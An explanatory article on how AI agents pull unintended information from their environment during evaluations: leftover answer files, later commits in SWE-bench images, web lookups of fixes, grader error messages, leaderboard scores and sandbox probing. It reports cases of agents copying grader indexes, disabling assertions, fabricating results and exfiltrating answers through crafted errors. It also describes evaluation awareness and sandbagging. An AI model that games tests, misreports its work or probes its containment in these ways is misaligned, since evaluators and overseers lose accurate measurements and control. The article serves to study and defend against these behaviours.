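# How AI Agents Extract Unintended Information from Incidental Artifacts in Their Environment

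## What incidental information is and how it leaks

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly calls a tool, such as a command shell or a web browser, reads the result, and chooses the next call. This exposes it to much more than its instructions. Folders hold leftover files, programs print error messages, caches keep the names of things someone looked up earlier, and some operations take longer than others. Sometimes one of these byproducts reveals something the people who set the task meant to hide, such as the answer to a test question or the fact that the agent is being tested. A score earned with this information may not measure the intended skill. An agent that can work out where it is running also knows more than the people containing it had planned for.

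Suppose an evaluator asks an agent to find the three faulty requests in a server log of 10,000 lines. The *harness* is the software that gives the agent its task and tools, runs it and collects its output. The agent works inside a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment meant to limit what it can read and affect. A *grader*, which may be a program, another model or a person, scores the output, here by comparing three line numbers with a stored list. The *transcript* is the full record of the run, including the agent's messages, reasoning, tool calls and tool results. The evaluator expects the agent to parse and filter the log. Instead, the agent lists the folder first and finds a small index file that somebody generated while building the task and forgot to move. The index lists the three faulty requests, so the agent copies them and the grader marks the answer correct.

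A score alone cannot distinguish a run in which the agent solved the task from one in which it found the answer. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue for reading transcripts because an agent that fixes a bug may have understood it or may have copied the patch from the project's version history, and it passes either way.

Something very close to the invented case has happened. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave agents multi-step tasks that had shortcuts available. One task was to extract certain request identifiers from a 50 MB service log, which takes roughly eight tool calls without a shortcut. In one run, OpenAI's model o3 listed the task folder, found the grader's index, and copied the identifiers from it in two calls. When Thaman hid that folder from the agent, it solved the task honestly. The agent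 therefore had the skill to do the task without the shortcut, which the first run alone could not have shown. Finding an existing answer like this is called *retrieval*, as opposed to deriving the answer by doing the task.

The index file is an *incidental artifact*, meaning anything the environment produces or leaves behind that nobody meant to inform the agent, such as a log, a cache entry or a delay. A *leak* is a path by which an incidental artifact carries information about something meant to be hidden. Most incidental artifacts leak nothing of interest. Whether one does depends on what the test is for, so inspecting the file is not enough to tell. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asks whether the information would be available in the realistic setting that the test imitates. A programmer fixing a bug at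 work can read the project's history up to that point, but not a fix that hasn't been written yet. The part of a version history after the date of the bug is therefore a leak, while the earlier part is ordinary working material.

According to NIST, a measurement's validity depends on whether the solution violates the evaluator's intent, not on what the model intended or should have understood. Even if an agent sincerely takes the index file for one of its inputs, the test still fails to measure log analysis.

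### Reading, provoking and altering

An agent can extract incidental information in two ways. It can read what is already in its environment, as with the index file, or it can provoke the environment into revealing more, for instance by sending a request it expects to fail and studying the error, or by submitting a half-finished answer to see how it scores. Altering the environment is different. An agent that rewrites a test, or changes the scoring script so that a wrong answer passes, produces a result directly and may extract no information.

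Computer security makes a similar distinction. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines a passive attack as one that tries to learn or use information from a system without affecting its resources, and an active attack as one that tries to alter those resources or affect their operation. Reading is clearly passive and altering active. Provoking is harder to classify, because a request that makes a server print an error briefly affects its operation, even if it changes nothing permanently. The comparison is also imperfect because Shirey uses "attack" only for an intentional attempt to evade security and violate a system's policy, and an agent that opens a file it has permission to open does not evade security.

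Editing files and reading them require different defences. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark in which agents repair real past bugs in open-source software. CAISI found several models editing its test files, but none of them gained by it because the scoring system restores the original tests before grading. Restoring files doesn't help once an agent has read an answer, so the designer has to remove the file containing the answer before the run starts.

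### Memorised answers and grader gaming

A correct answer can also come from the model's training. If a test and its solutions were on the web when the developer gathered training data, the model may remember them. CAISI calls this training-data contamination, and uses *solution contamination* for cases where the agent finds the solution during the run. Writing new questions after a model's release rules out memory, but an agent with internet access can still look those questions up once somebody has published them. A sandbox with no network and no stray files prevents the agent from finding solutions during the run, but not from remembering them. A leaked solution normally reaches the agent through a tool call, so the transcript records where it came from, while a remembered answer has no such record.

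Cutting off network access does not prevent every leak, because the environment itself can contain the solution. In CAISI's tests on Cybench, a set of *capture-the-flag tests*, agents found a solution in a task configuration file accidentally left accessible. These tests are hacking exercises in which a player proves success by recovering a hidden string, called the flag. Earlier runs can also leave useful information behind. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes the company's model Claude gaining an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by examining version history from previous attempts.

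*Grader gaming* is scoring well by exploiting a gap in the grader without doing the intended task. Hamin and Edelman, introducing CAISI's findings, describe it and solution contamination as the two main forms of cheating on evaluations. In a bug-fixing task, for example, the evaluator wants the bug fixed, but the grader only checks that the tests pass. In one of CAISI's transcripts, the task was to repair code in which an assertion, a built-in check that stops the program when a condition does not hold, kept failing. OpenAI's o4-mini disabled the assertion, which required no leaked information because everything it used was in the code it had been asked to repair.

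A single run can still involve both leakage and gaming. Thaman describes a five-step task that ends with a trained model and a report of its accuracy. The model DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script that checks submissions, inferred that the script never loads the trained model, and submitted plausible invented figures with an empty model file. It learned part of the grading rule from the script, then gamed the rule by submitting the figures. Thaman classifies this as "sequence manipulation", the skipping of required steps, rather than as leakage or gaming. Kirgis and colleagues put reading future code in version logs in the same category as returning hard-coded solutions. Rates from different studies therefore seldom measure exactly the same behavior.

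### Leakage in data mining, and side channels

People who build predictive models from data met this problem well before AI agents existed. *Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman and colleagues, 2012) defines leakage as the introduction of information about the target of a prediction that should not legitimately be available to the model. *Medical Data Mining* (Rosset, Perlich and colleagues, 2009) gives a toy example in which a model concludes that people who miss many work days are likely to be sick. This is true but useless for predicting sickness, because the missed days come after the person gets sick.

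Record numbers are a better example because they look harmless. A 2008 contest asked entrants to detect breast cancer from numerical features of mammograms. In *Breast Cancer Identification*, Perlich, Melville and colleagues (2008) reported that the patient's identification number predicted the disease. Of the 254 patients with numbers below 20,000, 36% had cancer. In the two higher ranges, the figure was between 1% and 2%. The team guessed that the organisers had merged data from different institutions. The organisers later explained that they had combined data from different time periods to get more positive cases.

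Deleting the patient numbers would not have removed the leak. Perlich and colleagues took only the non-cancerous spots and tried to predict the range of each patient's number from the 117 image features alone. This worked quite well for two of the four ranges they distinguished at the time, with scores of 0.865 and 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model trained without patient numbers could therefore still infer the source of the data from the images, and with it the likely rate of cancer. The team suspected that every entrant had unknowingly benefited.

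Removing an answer from data can leave a trace that reveals it. In a second contest, about pneumonia that patients caught in hospital, the organisers had to strip the diagnosis out of several linked tables, which left a telltale combination of missing codes. Rosset and colleagues estimated that this trace alone would score 0.84 on the same kind of scale, compared with 0.83 for the runner-up's whole entry. Their winning entry scored 0.88. Their software for combining the tables also scored 0.88 when they did not point it to the trace, and they concluded that it had probably found the leak by another route. Designers who delete answers from an agent's environment face the same difficulty, further complicated because an agent decides what to open next, while a data-mining model receives a fixed table.

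In computer security, a *side channel* is a leak through how a system behaves rather than through its intended output. NIST's security glossary entry covers inferring a secret from a program's running time (a timing attack) or memory use, or from physical effects such as power consumption and electromagnetic emissions. The time a grader takes to reject a wrong answer could be a side channel, but the index file is not one, because its contents reveal the answer. A side channel leaks information without anyone trying to send it, whereas in a *covert channel* two parties cooperate to communicate over a path not meant for communication. Covert channels are one part of the confinement problem, the problem of stopping a program from passing on what it has read.

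### How much a clue gives away

Identifying one of N equally likely items takes log₂ N bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the remaining possibilities. BrowseComp, a test for agents that research questions on the web, has 1,266 questions, according to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025). To work out which question it has been given, an agent needs log₂ 1,266, or about 10.3 bits, so eleven well-chosen yes-or-no answers would be enough. A clue that rules out all but an eighth of the questions supplies three of those bits and leaves about 158 candidates. In the log example, there are about 167 billion ways to choose three lines out of 10,000, so an agent gets about 37 bits from a single read of the index file.

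Bits express how far a clue narrows the field, on the assumption that the clue is sound. For clues that only make something more or less likely, the useful measure is the *likelihood ratio*, the last term in this formula:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(clue if true) / P(clue if false)

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. In the cancer data, 118 of 1,712 patients had cancer, so the odds before anyone looks at a patient's number are 118 to 1,594, or about 0.074. Perlich and colleagues report that about 77% of the patients with cancer had a number below 20,000, against about 10.2% of the others, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 7.5. Multiplying the two gives odds of about 0.56, equivalent to the 36% probability the team observed. Very high numbers were evidence against cancer. More than 1,000 patients had numbers above 4,870,000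 and none of them had cancer, so the ratio for those numbers is zero in that sample. A clue with a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, even if it looks odd.

The formula gives how much a clue should shift an agent's belief, even if the agent never calculates it, so we can use it to judge whether an agent has misread a clue. For example, if placeholder names such as "John Doe" were 7.5 times as common in tests as in real tasks, an agent that encounters tests and real tasks equally often should be about 88% confident that it is in a test when it sees one. If real tasks outnumber tests by a hundred to one, it should be only about 7% confident. An agent that treats the name as proof of a test in the second case is drawing a bad conclusion from a real clue.

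### What an agent may infer

The hidden fact may be the answer to the task, the grader's scoring rule, a detail of the system around the agent, or whether the run is a test. A leaked answer usually spoils one task, but a leaked scoring rule can spoil every task that shares the grader.

Facts about the surrounding system matter more for containment than for evaluation scores. *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes an experiment in which staff at the UK's AI Security Institute put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox and prompted it to learn what it could about how and why they had deployed it. The agent identified the institute from domain names in the network configuration, found an employee's full name through a username, and identified the cloud provider from hardware identifiers. One request returned more than a thousand model names,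 from which the agent reconstructed an accurate chronology of the institute's research themes. Because the prompt asked the agent to explore, the experiment is evidence of how much information such an environment contains, but not of how often agents look for it without being prompted.

OpenClaw also concluded that it was being evaluated, reasoning from the nature of its deployment and what it knew of the institute's work. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's belief, correct or not, that it is being tested, and it can occur separately from everything else on the list. Thaman's instructions to the agents never mentioned evaluation, and an agent can find a grader's index while exploring a folder without forming a view about whether it is in a test. An agent may also recognise a test without knowing the answer. The concern then is that it may act differently from how it would in ordinary use,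 or underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Evaluation is probably the hardest of the four facts to hide. A designer can delete an index file, but AISI points out that removing everything else may not help, because an empty environment is itself a sign of a test.

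## Files, version history and identifiers left in the test environment

Evaluators build many coding tests from bugs that programmers have already fixed in public. Each bug comes with a written report of the problem, a fix by someone who knew the project, and tests that the fixed code passes, so the evaluator has little left to write. But because the fix is already public, the evaluator has to restore the whole environment to its state before the fix. Anything left over from a later date may contain the fix or hint that one exists.

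### The history leak in SWE-bench

SWE-bench, the best-known test of this kind, has 2,294 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, the agent gets an *issue* (a user's report of a bug or a missing feature) and the code as it stood just before the project accepted the *pull request* (the proposed change) that resolved the issue. The agent succeeds if its code passes the tests from after the pull request. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 problems that human reviewers checked.

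These projects keep their history in Git, a program that stores every saved change, or *commit*, in a hidden folder next to the code. The SWE-bench set-up script copied a project with its complete history, set the visible files back to the commit before the fix, and removed the link to the online copy. The agent saw an old version of the project with no obvious way to update it. But resetting the files did not delete the later commits from the hidden folder, and version tags, the labels that mark each release, could lead to them.

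The research group Epoch AI found later commits in the version history while shrinking the SWE-bench images, the saved environments from which each sandbox starts. In a typical problem from the web framework Django, the history took up 291 MB of the 330 MB that the set-up script added. Epoch AI's engineer warned that a sophisticated model could in theory access the later commits, but thought this unlikely to matter for the models of the time. Epoch AI kept the history because the smaller images had to match the originals.

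In 2025 researchers at Meta reported that agents were finding the fixes in the version history. In one run, an agent working on the testing tool pytest remarked that later versions had already fixed the bug, and began applying the same fix. Members of the SWE-bench team replied that they had believed their earlier clean-up was enough. They had read many transcripts without noticing the problem, and thought that only recent models did this, in a small fraction of runs. The evidence for this was weak at the time, since the report relied on a quick search and nobody could check the existing runs automatically. The team then removed the later commits from the images. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain mentions a further round of clean-up in early 2026.

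CAISI searched its older transcripts, which covered 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks with one run per model on each, and found little of this. Anthropic's Opus 4 sometimes viewed later commits, but never the fix for the bug it was working on. In one run it searched the history for a string of digits connected with the tests and found an April 2019 commit that changed how the project tested the relevant behavior. A later commit can therefore reveal something about the grading even if it doesn't contain the fix.

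In two of the 498 tasks, OpenAI's o3 used the internet to get a newer version of the library and read how someone else had fixed the problem. CAISI had left internet access on so that agents could install the software a task needed. It found no such case for the other four models it checked, though it warns that its search tool can miss cases.

Deleting the later commits would not have stopped o3. *The Verification Horizon*, a 2026 paper on rewards for coding agents, lists "repository-history mining" and "external fix lookup" as separate behaviors, and preventing one does not prevent the other. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which documents how the group now runs the benchmark, describes a harness that addresses both. The harness blocks network access, installs each task's software beforehand, and removes all history after the date of the issue but keeps the earlier history.

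The leak can also affect training. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior led to a reward, so if the fix is in the environment, training can teach a model to look for it. Xiao, Xia, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* that they found the same bug in the official SWE-bench images while developing a model at Xiaomi. They trained another model, Qwen3-32B, in uncleaned images and tracked its attempts to read future commits by counting telltale keywords in its runs. This count is a rough indicator because it includes failed attempts and probably some innocent reading of history. For their own model, they cleaned the training images and switched to the newest official images for evaluation.

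### Cursor's audit of SWE-bench Pro

Cursor, a company that sells an AI code editor, got a very different result from CAISI's two cases in 498, which alone would make this a minor problem. Cursor used a newer model and a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended in February 2026 as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives as one reason that all the frontier models it tested could reproduce some of the older benchmark's fixes or problem descriptions from memory. According to Hanks, in *SWE-bench Pro*, OpenAI has since audited SWE-bench Pro too and withdrawn its recommendation.

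Jain reports that Cursor used an AI auditor to examine 731 runs of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at "max" effort. The auditor saw the problem statement and the whole transcript, and judged whether the agent had retrieved the known answer. It did not see whether the run had passed, so it could not treat successes with more suspicion than failures. Jain gives no error rate for the auditor, whereas CAISI had people confirm each successful case it reported.

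The auditor concluded that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the fix. In 57% of all runs, the agent found the accepted pull request or the corrected source file online and reproduced the fix almost word for word. In 9%, it found the fixing commit in the project's history and took the patch from there. A few agents found more than the fix. One came across a copy of a SWE-bench page that showed the hidden tests and the reference solution. Another obtained the hidden test files and hard-coded the error message the tests expected.

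Cursor then reran the benchmark in a stricter harness. This harness replaces the project's history with a single commit before the agent starts, and restores the original history only for scoring. It also blocks all network connections except to a list of package registries, the sites where programmers get software libraries. The score of Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

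It is tempting to conclude that 63% of the original score was fake, but the numbers do not support that. If the audited runs are the ones behind the 87.1% score, the arithmetic for Opus 4.8 is as follows:

| Quantity | Calculation | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Successes in the standard harness | 87.1% of 731 | about 637 |
| Successes that retrieved the fix | 63% of 637 | about 401 |
| Successes in the strict harness | 73.0% of 731 | about 534 |
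| Successes lost | 637 − 534 | about 103 |

If the agent had been unable to solve any of the 401 tasks without looking up the fix, sealing the environment would have left only 236 successes, a score of about 32%. It left 534. For most of the tasks where the agent retrieved a fix, it could apparently have written one that passed. How much retrieval inflates a score depends on how often the agent retrieves and on how often it would otherwise have failed:

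inflation = share of tasks solved by retrieval × chance of failing those tasks without it

Here the share is 401 out of 731, or about 55%, and the inflation is 14.1 points, so the chance of failing is about 26%. This assumes that the strict harness did not affect the tasks the agent had solved by itself. Evaluators would badly underrate this model if they threw out every run containing a lookup, and overrate it if they ignored the lookups.

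The two scores come from separate runs, and an agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next for reasons unrelated to leaks. The figure of 103 is therefore a net difference, and we cannot say which tasks the agent would have failed without the fix.

The 14.1-point drop is also an imprecise measure of the effect of leaked answers. The strict harness removes the project's earlier history, which a real programmer would have, and access to any useful documentation on the web. Without these, the agent may have failed some tasks that it would otherwise have solved honestly, in which case the drop overstates the inflation. The drop could also understate it, because the model may still remember fixes from training, although OpenAI found this to be much rarer on SWE-bench Pro than on SWE-bench Verified. Package registries also carry newer versions of some libraries, and CAISI had already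 seen o3 read newer code that it got through a package manager. Jain calls the network filter a best-effort control and treats the drop as a proxy for the combined effect of the leaks.

### Which models lose most

Composer 2.5 lost 20.7 points on SWE-bench Pro, the largest drop in the study. Opus 4.6, an older Claude model, lost less than one. Jain gives more detail for SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark. These are some of the results, each at the model's highest listed effort setting:

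| Model | Standard harness | Strict harness | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
| Opus 4.7 | 84.80% | 80.47% | 4.3 |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.00% | 75.20% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.4 |

The gap grows with each release among the Claude models. Jain concludes that this kind of reward hacking is far more common in newer and more sophisticated models, but notes that OpenAI's GPT models do not show the same increase. GPT-5.5 has a slightly smaller gap than GPT-5.4 at the same setting. The gap also does not rise steadily with effort. Opus 4.8 lost 5.2 points at low effort, 3.8 at high and 9.1 at max.

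The leaks also changed the order of the models. Jain lists 18 combinations of model and effort setting. Composer 2.5 ranks ninth in the standard harness, just ahead of GPT-5.4 at its highest setting, but last in the strict harness. Opus 4.6 at its highest setting moves from fifteenth to eighth, though its score barely changes. The published ranking would have misled someone choosing a model more than the average gap of a few points suggests.

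A model may show only a small gap even if it looked up answers. In May 2026 VentureBeat reported on an audit by the company Datacurve, which noted that the SWE-bench Pro environments included the full project history. Datacurve judged that Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 had each cheated in more than 12% of the SWE-bench Pro runs it reviewed, while most models ignored the history. Yet Cursor measured a gap of less than one point for Opus 4.6 on the same benchmark. The two companies may have used different prompts and harnesses, and Opus 4.6 may have looked at the history more often in Datacurve's runs. The model may also have mostly looked up fixes it could have written itself, which would have added little to its score.

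Jain also notes that the size of the gaps depends on the prompt, and that attempts increased when Cursor instructed the model to keep working without stopping. The 63% comes from one model with one set of instructions, so an evaluator who used a different prompt could get a noticeably different figure from the same model.

Cursor has a commercial interest in these findings. It sells a coding product, competes with the companies whose models it tested, and uses the article to recommend evaluations built from private code, including its own CursorBench. Datacurve likewise published its audit alongside its own benchmark, DeepSWE. But the worst result on SWE-bench Pro in Cursor's study belongs to Cursor's own model, Composer, and Jain writes that the company does not treat Composer's standard score there as reliable. Cursor probably would not have published that result if it were only trying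 to make itself look good. The sealed rerun is also easier to trust than the audit, because it compares test results and does not depend on an AI auditor's judgment.

The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a similar fix for the center's own runs. The agent sees a clean project with no later history, and the environment blocks GitHub, which hosts the original projects. This is narrower than Cursor's approach of blocking everything not on an approved list, and it might not have stopped the agent that found the hidden tests on a copied page. The center warns that more capable models may find other ways around the intended task.

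A benchmark fix only helps people who use the updated version. Cursor's images predated the SWE-bench team's fix, so its agents could still find commits that had been removed from newer copies. The Center for AI Safety warns that the official SWE-bench Pro images in one widely used registry may also remain unpatched. Two groups can therefore report scores under the same benchmark name when only one of them has removed the answers.

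### A bug that would not reproduce

In another of Jain's cases, the clue came from installed software rather than the version history or the web. The task, from SWE-bench Multilingual, concerned a 2019 issue in jq, a command-line program for processing data. The agent first tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq already installed on the system. That copy worked correctly because the image had been built after the jq developers fixed the bug. The agent inferred that somebody had already solved the issue, and according to Jain this pushed it toward searching for the fix instead of working one out.

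The agent here learned that an answer existed because the code it had to repair was older than the program installed beside it, though no file contained the answer itself. Evaluators can easily create such mismatches by accident. Epoch AI observed that the SWE-bench build files generally do not fix the versions of the software they install, so the contents of an image depend on when it was built. Epoch AI raised this because it makes results hard to reproduce, but it also means that an environment can contain software newer than the bug.

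Whether the agent's inference was a good one depends on how often bugs fail to reproduce for other reasons. The report may leave out a necessary setting, or the bug may occur only on another operating system. The likelihood ratio from the previous section can be applied with made-up numbers. Suppose the agent starts out thinking there is a one in ten chance that the installed program already includes the fix, which gives prior odds of 1:9. Suppose also that the bug fails to reproduce 95% of the time if the program includes the fix, and 10% of the time if it does not. Then:

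likelihood ratio = 0.95 / 0.10 = 9.5

posterior odds = (1/9) × 9.5 ≈ 1.06, or a probability of about 51%

With these illustrative figures, a failed reproduction raises the agent's estimate of a fix from unlikely to about even. If bugs failed to reproduce 30% of the time for unrelated reasons, the ratio would fall to about 3.2 and the probability to about 26%. Repeating the same attempt would add almost no information, because a missing setting would spoil every attempt. Checking the installed program's version number would be much more informative.

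The starting odds matter just as much. An agent that notices the issue dates from 2019 has good reason to start well above one in ten, since maintainers have had years to deal with it. But old, already-fixed bugs are also common in ordinary programming because people often run outdated code. The agent could be quite sure that a fix exists and still have little reason to think it is being tested.

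One transcript is not enough to tell how much the clue changed the agent's behavior. Opus 4.8 looked up fixes in more than half of its SWE-bench Pro runs, so it might have searched without the clue. Running the task many times with the 2019 version of jq installed and many times with the newer one would separate the clue's effect from the model's general habit of looking up fixes. Cursor's strict harness, as Jain describes it, replaces the project's history and filters the network but does not change the installed programs. The clue is therefore still there, but it is less useful because the agent can no longer reach most of the places where it could look for the fix.

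### Answer files in terminal tasks

Tests that do not come from public bugs have no later commits to hide, but they still have answers that an agent may find. In a terminal task, for example, an agent works in a command shell to do something such as repair a configuration or process data. The task's author also has to write a solution or a set of checks, and may leave either where the agent can read it. The grader's index in Thaman's log task was one such file. *The Verification Horizon* calls taking a ready-made patch from the environment or the web "solution artifact retrieval" and lists it separately from mining the version history, because the agent does not have to reconstruct anything.

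*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) measures this by adding decoy files with solutions and tests to 89 existing terminal tasks and recording every time an agent opens or changes one. Because the record consists of file accesses, nobody has to interpret a transcript. The paper describes its rates as a lower bound on reward hacking, because it only records access to the planted files. However, the rates also include agents that glance at a solution and then do the work themselves. As with Cursor's 401 retrievals, it is also unclear from the rate how many tasks the agent would otherwise have failed.

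Model developers generate tasks automatically to get enough practice material for reinforcement learning. Accidental answer files are a greater worry in these tasks because nobody reads each one. In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026) screened a collection of generated terminal environments called TMax for eight kinds of defect, including weak checks and instructions that did not match the checks. More than 60% of the environments had at least one defect, which shows how little checking some generated tasks get before developers train on them. Because the defects are of many kinds, the figure does not measure how often answers leak. Yao, Pang and colleagues also acknowledge that their screening flags some sound environments and misses some defective ones.

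Yao and colleagues then removed the environments that a strong model, GPT-5.4, failed to solve in two attempts, leaving about 3,500, fewer than 30% of the original collection. Models trained on this smaller set, with an added penalty for repetitive behavior, improved more than models trained on the full set. Developers may therefore lose little by discarding doubtful tasks, although the experiment combined several changes and does not isolate the effect of removing leaks.

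An agent that is rewarded for finding an answer file in training may learn to search folders for answers before starting work, and may continue to do this in tests and ordinary use.

### Names that lead to answers

Sometimes the environment contains only a name the agent can look up, rather than an answer or a hint. This happened with ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple turn-based games for testing whether an agent can work out unfamiliar rules. The agent gets no instructions, so it has to discover by playing what its actions do and what counts as winning. Its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. Since 25 of the games are public, their solutions may be online, and an agent that knows which game it is playing could skip the discovery.

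*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes an early, unsuccessful attempt to hide the game's identity from the agent. The agent ran in an isolated container, the game software ran behind a separate server, and the prompt mentioned neither the game's real name nor ARC. Later audits found that some files still contained the word ARC in comments or settings. The server's interface exposed the real game identifier, although the program through which the agent played filtered it out. The identifier also appeared in the list of running processes, because it was part of the command that started the controlling program, and the agent could search the web.

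By the measure from the previous section, the identifier contains only log₂ 25, or about 4.6 bits, which is enough to pick one game out of 25 but far less than a complete solution. It is valuable because an agent can use it as a search term. The identifier and the web access were each fairly harmless alone, but together they could lead to a full record of how to win.

Rodionov checked the old runs to see how the agents had used this information. In one clear case, an agent using GPT-5.5 appears to have downloaded a scorecard or related material for the game it was playing. Several other agents searched the web but apparently found nothing useful. In an even older run, an agent using GPT-5.4 seems to have started a second copy of the game, where it could try out moves without affecting its score. That copy was a different kind of leak, because it let the agent learn the rules by experiment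 without knowing the game's name. Rodionov also observed that simpler agents, with fewer constraints on how they worked, used unintended routes more often.

Rodionov discarded the results from the vulnerable harness and closed each route. The new harness keeps the identifier and every mention of ARC out of the agent's files, settings, process list and server responses. Web search is off, the agent can reach only the services that run its model, and the server will not start a second game. Removing the name matters even without web access, because a model released after the games became public may have seen solutions in training, and the name could help it recall them.

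In a follow-up, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, Rodionov (2026) used this kind of harness to test GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out after the public games. In one configuration, the model completed every level of all 25 games and scored about 99% of the maximum for efficiency. Rodionov claims only that the public set is now too easy for the agent, because nobody has yet tested it on games it could not have seen. Hiding a game's name makes it harder for a model to recall a memorized solution, but the model might still recognize the game from the screen.

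## Error messages, scores and answers held by the grader

Even without leftover files, an environment can still leak information through its grader. A grader needs the correct answer, or some way to recognise it, so whatever it reports depends on that answer. An agent that can read the report and try again learns a little about the answer each time, even when the only feedback is "wrong".

How much the agent learns depends on the kind of reply the grader gives. If a mathematics problem has a whole-number answer from 0 to 999, identifying it takes about 10 bits of information. The reply to a first blind guess provides only about 0.01 bits on average, because it is almost always "wrong", which rules out one candidate in a thousand. If the grader also reported whether each guess was too high or too low, the agent would need at most ten guesses. An error message that quotes the expected answer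 reveals all 10 bits at once.

### Error reports in the Meta-Agent Challenge

*The Meta-Agent Challenge* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can build another agent. In the science part of the test, the agent writes a program that answers multiple-choice questions using a small language model. It submits the program to a grading service, gets feedback on a set of development questions, and keeps improving it until the agent stops or runs out of time. The final score comes from a separate test set. The grading service runs in its own container, which holds the answers to both sets. Lu and colleagues designed the service to return the overall accuracy and whether the program got each development question right, but never the answers.

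During the benchmark's development, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex extracted the answers through error messages. It submitted programs that deliberately failed with an error containing the record of one question, including the letter of the correct answer. The service sent the full error report back to the agent, which repeated this until it had all 591 development questions and their answers. Nobody had asked it to look for weaknesses in the service.

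The leak needed two faults. The service returned error text written by the submitted program, so the program could send out anything it could read. The program could also read the answers, although the paper's specification gives it only each question's number and text. If the records had left out the answers, a full error report would have revealed only the development questions, which the agent could already access. Shorter error reports would help, but keeping the answers away from submitted code is probably safer, because a program can produce output in other ways.

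The leak did not affect the test set. The 198 test questions come from a different benchmark, so the 591 answers did not help with them. The service also requires a secret code to grade test questions, and the script containing that code is added to the agent's container only after development ends.

Even without the error reports, an agent could find many of the development answers by elimination, because the service marks every question right or wrong and a multiple-choice question has few options. Lu and colleagues have an auditing agent look for this kind of repeated guessing after each run. The second set of questions is a stronger protection, because the agent gets no feedback on it.

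The auditor flagged five of the 117 scored runs for various kinds of cheating, and Lu and colleagues found that cheating had not raised the test score in any of them. Two of the flagged runs, both by GPT-5.3-Codex, scored far below its other attempts at the same tasks. It scored 1.7% on competition mathematics, against 25.0% and 38.3% in its other two runs, and 6.0% on bug repair, against 41.2% and 40.8%. Cheating may have used up time that the agent could have spent on its program, or agents may cheat more when the program isn't working, but three runs per task are too few to tell.

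### What repeated scores give away

Organisers of machine learning competitions had encountered a slower version of this leak years earlier. On Kaggle, which hosts such competitions, the organiser publishes test items without their labels, and competitors submit predicted labels. Kaggle uses some of the hidden labels to compute a public score, which the competitor sees after each submission, and the rest to determine the final ranking.

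Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, worked out how far a competitor could inflate the public score using nothing except earlier scores. Suppose every label is 0 or 1 and the competitor guesses at random. Most submissions score close to half, but some score slightly above it by luck, and these agree with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance. One such submission is worthless. A majority vote over many of them strengthens the small agreement they share, so the combined list can score well above half although the competitor knows nothing about the subject. After k submissions scored on n hidden labels, the gap between the public score and the true one can grow in proportion to

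√(k / n)

so four times as many submissions double the error.

In Blum and Hardt's simulation, 4,000 of 12,000 labels determined the public score. The final submission scored much better than chance on the leaderboard but no better than chance on the other 8,000 labels. Kaggle's main precautions at the time were limiting how often people could submit and, to some extent, rounding the scores. Its rounding to five decimal places made no difference here. By Blum and Hardt's analysis, the attack works as long as the rounding is finer than about 1/√n for n public labels, or 0.016 for 4,000. A leaderboard of that size would have to round scores to the nearest percentage point or two to get much protection.

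Their alternative, the Ladder mechanism, keeps a record of each competitor's best score. If a new submission beats that score by more than a set margin, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it shows the old score again. Someone who submits random guesses therefore gets the same number back almost every time and cannot tell which guesses were slightly lucky. Blum and Hardt proved that with a suitable margin the error is, with high probability, at most of the order of

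(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

With 4,000 labels, increasing the number of submissions from 10 to 1,000 multiplies the first expression by ten and this one by only about 1.13. They also proved that no mechanism can guarantee an error below the order of √(log k / n), which limits how much a better design could improve on the Ladder.

The proof works by counting how much the replies can reveal. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so if every improvement has to exceed a margin η, there can be only about 1/η improvements, however many times the competitor submits. The whole history of replies to t submissions then fits into

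(1/η + 2) × log₂(4t/η) bits

For a margin of 0.05 and 1,000 submissions, this comes to about 360 bits, while the 4,000 hidden labels hold up to 4,000 bits. An exact score on those labels can carry up to 12 bits, so 1,000 exact scores could carry up to 12,000 bits, in principle more than enough to determine every label.

Blum and Hardt tested whether holding back scores hurts honest competitors by replaying 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality. They used a version of the Ladder that sets its margin with a statistical test. The rankings barely changed, and in the top ten of the final ranking, only the sixth and eighth places swapped. Little overfitting had occurred in that contest, so the replay is evidence that the Ladder does little harm when nobody is exploiting the leaderboard. The evidence that it helps when somebody is exploiting the leaderboard comes from the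 proof and the simulation.

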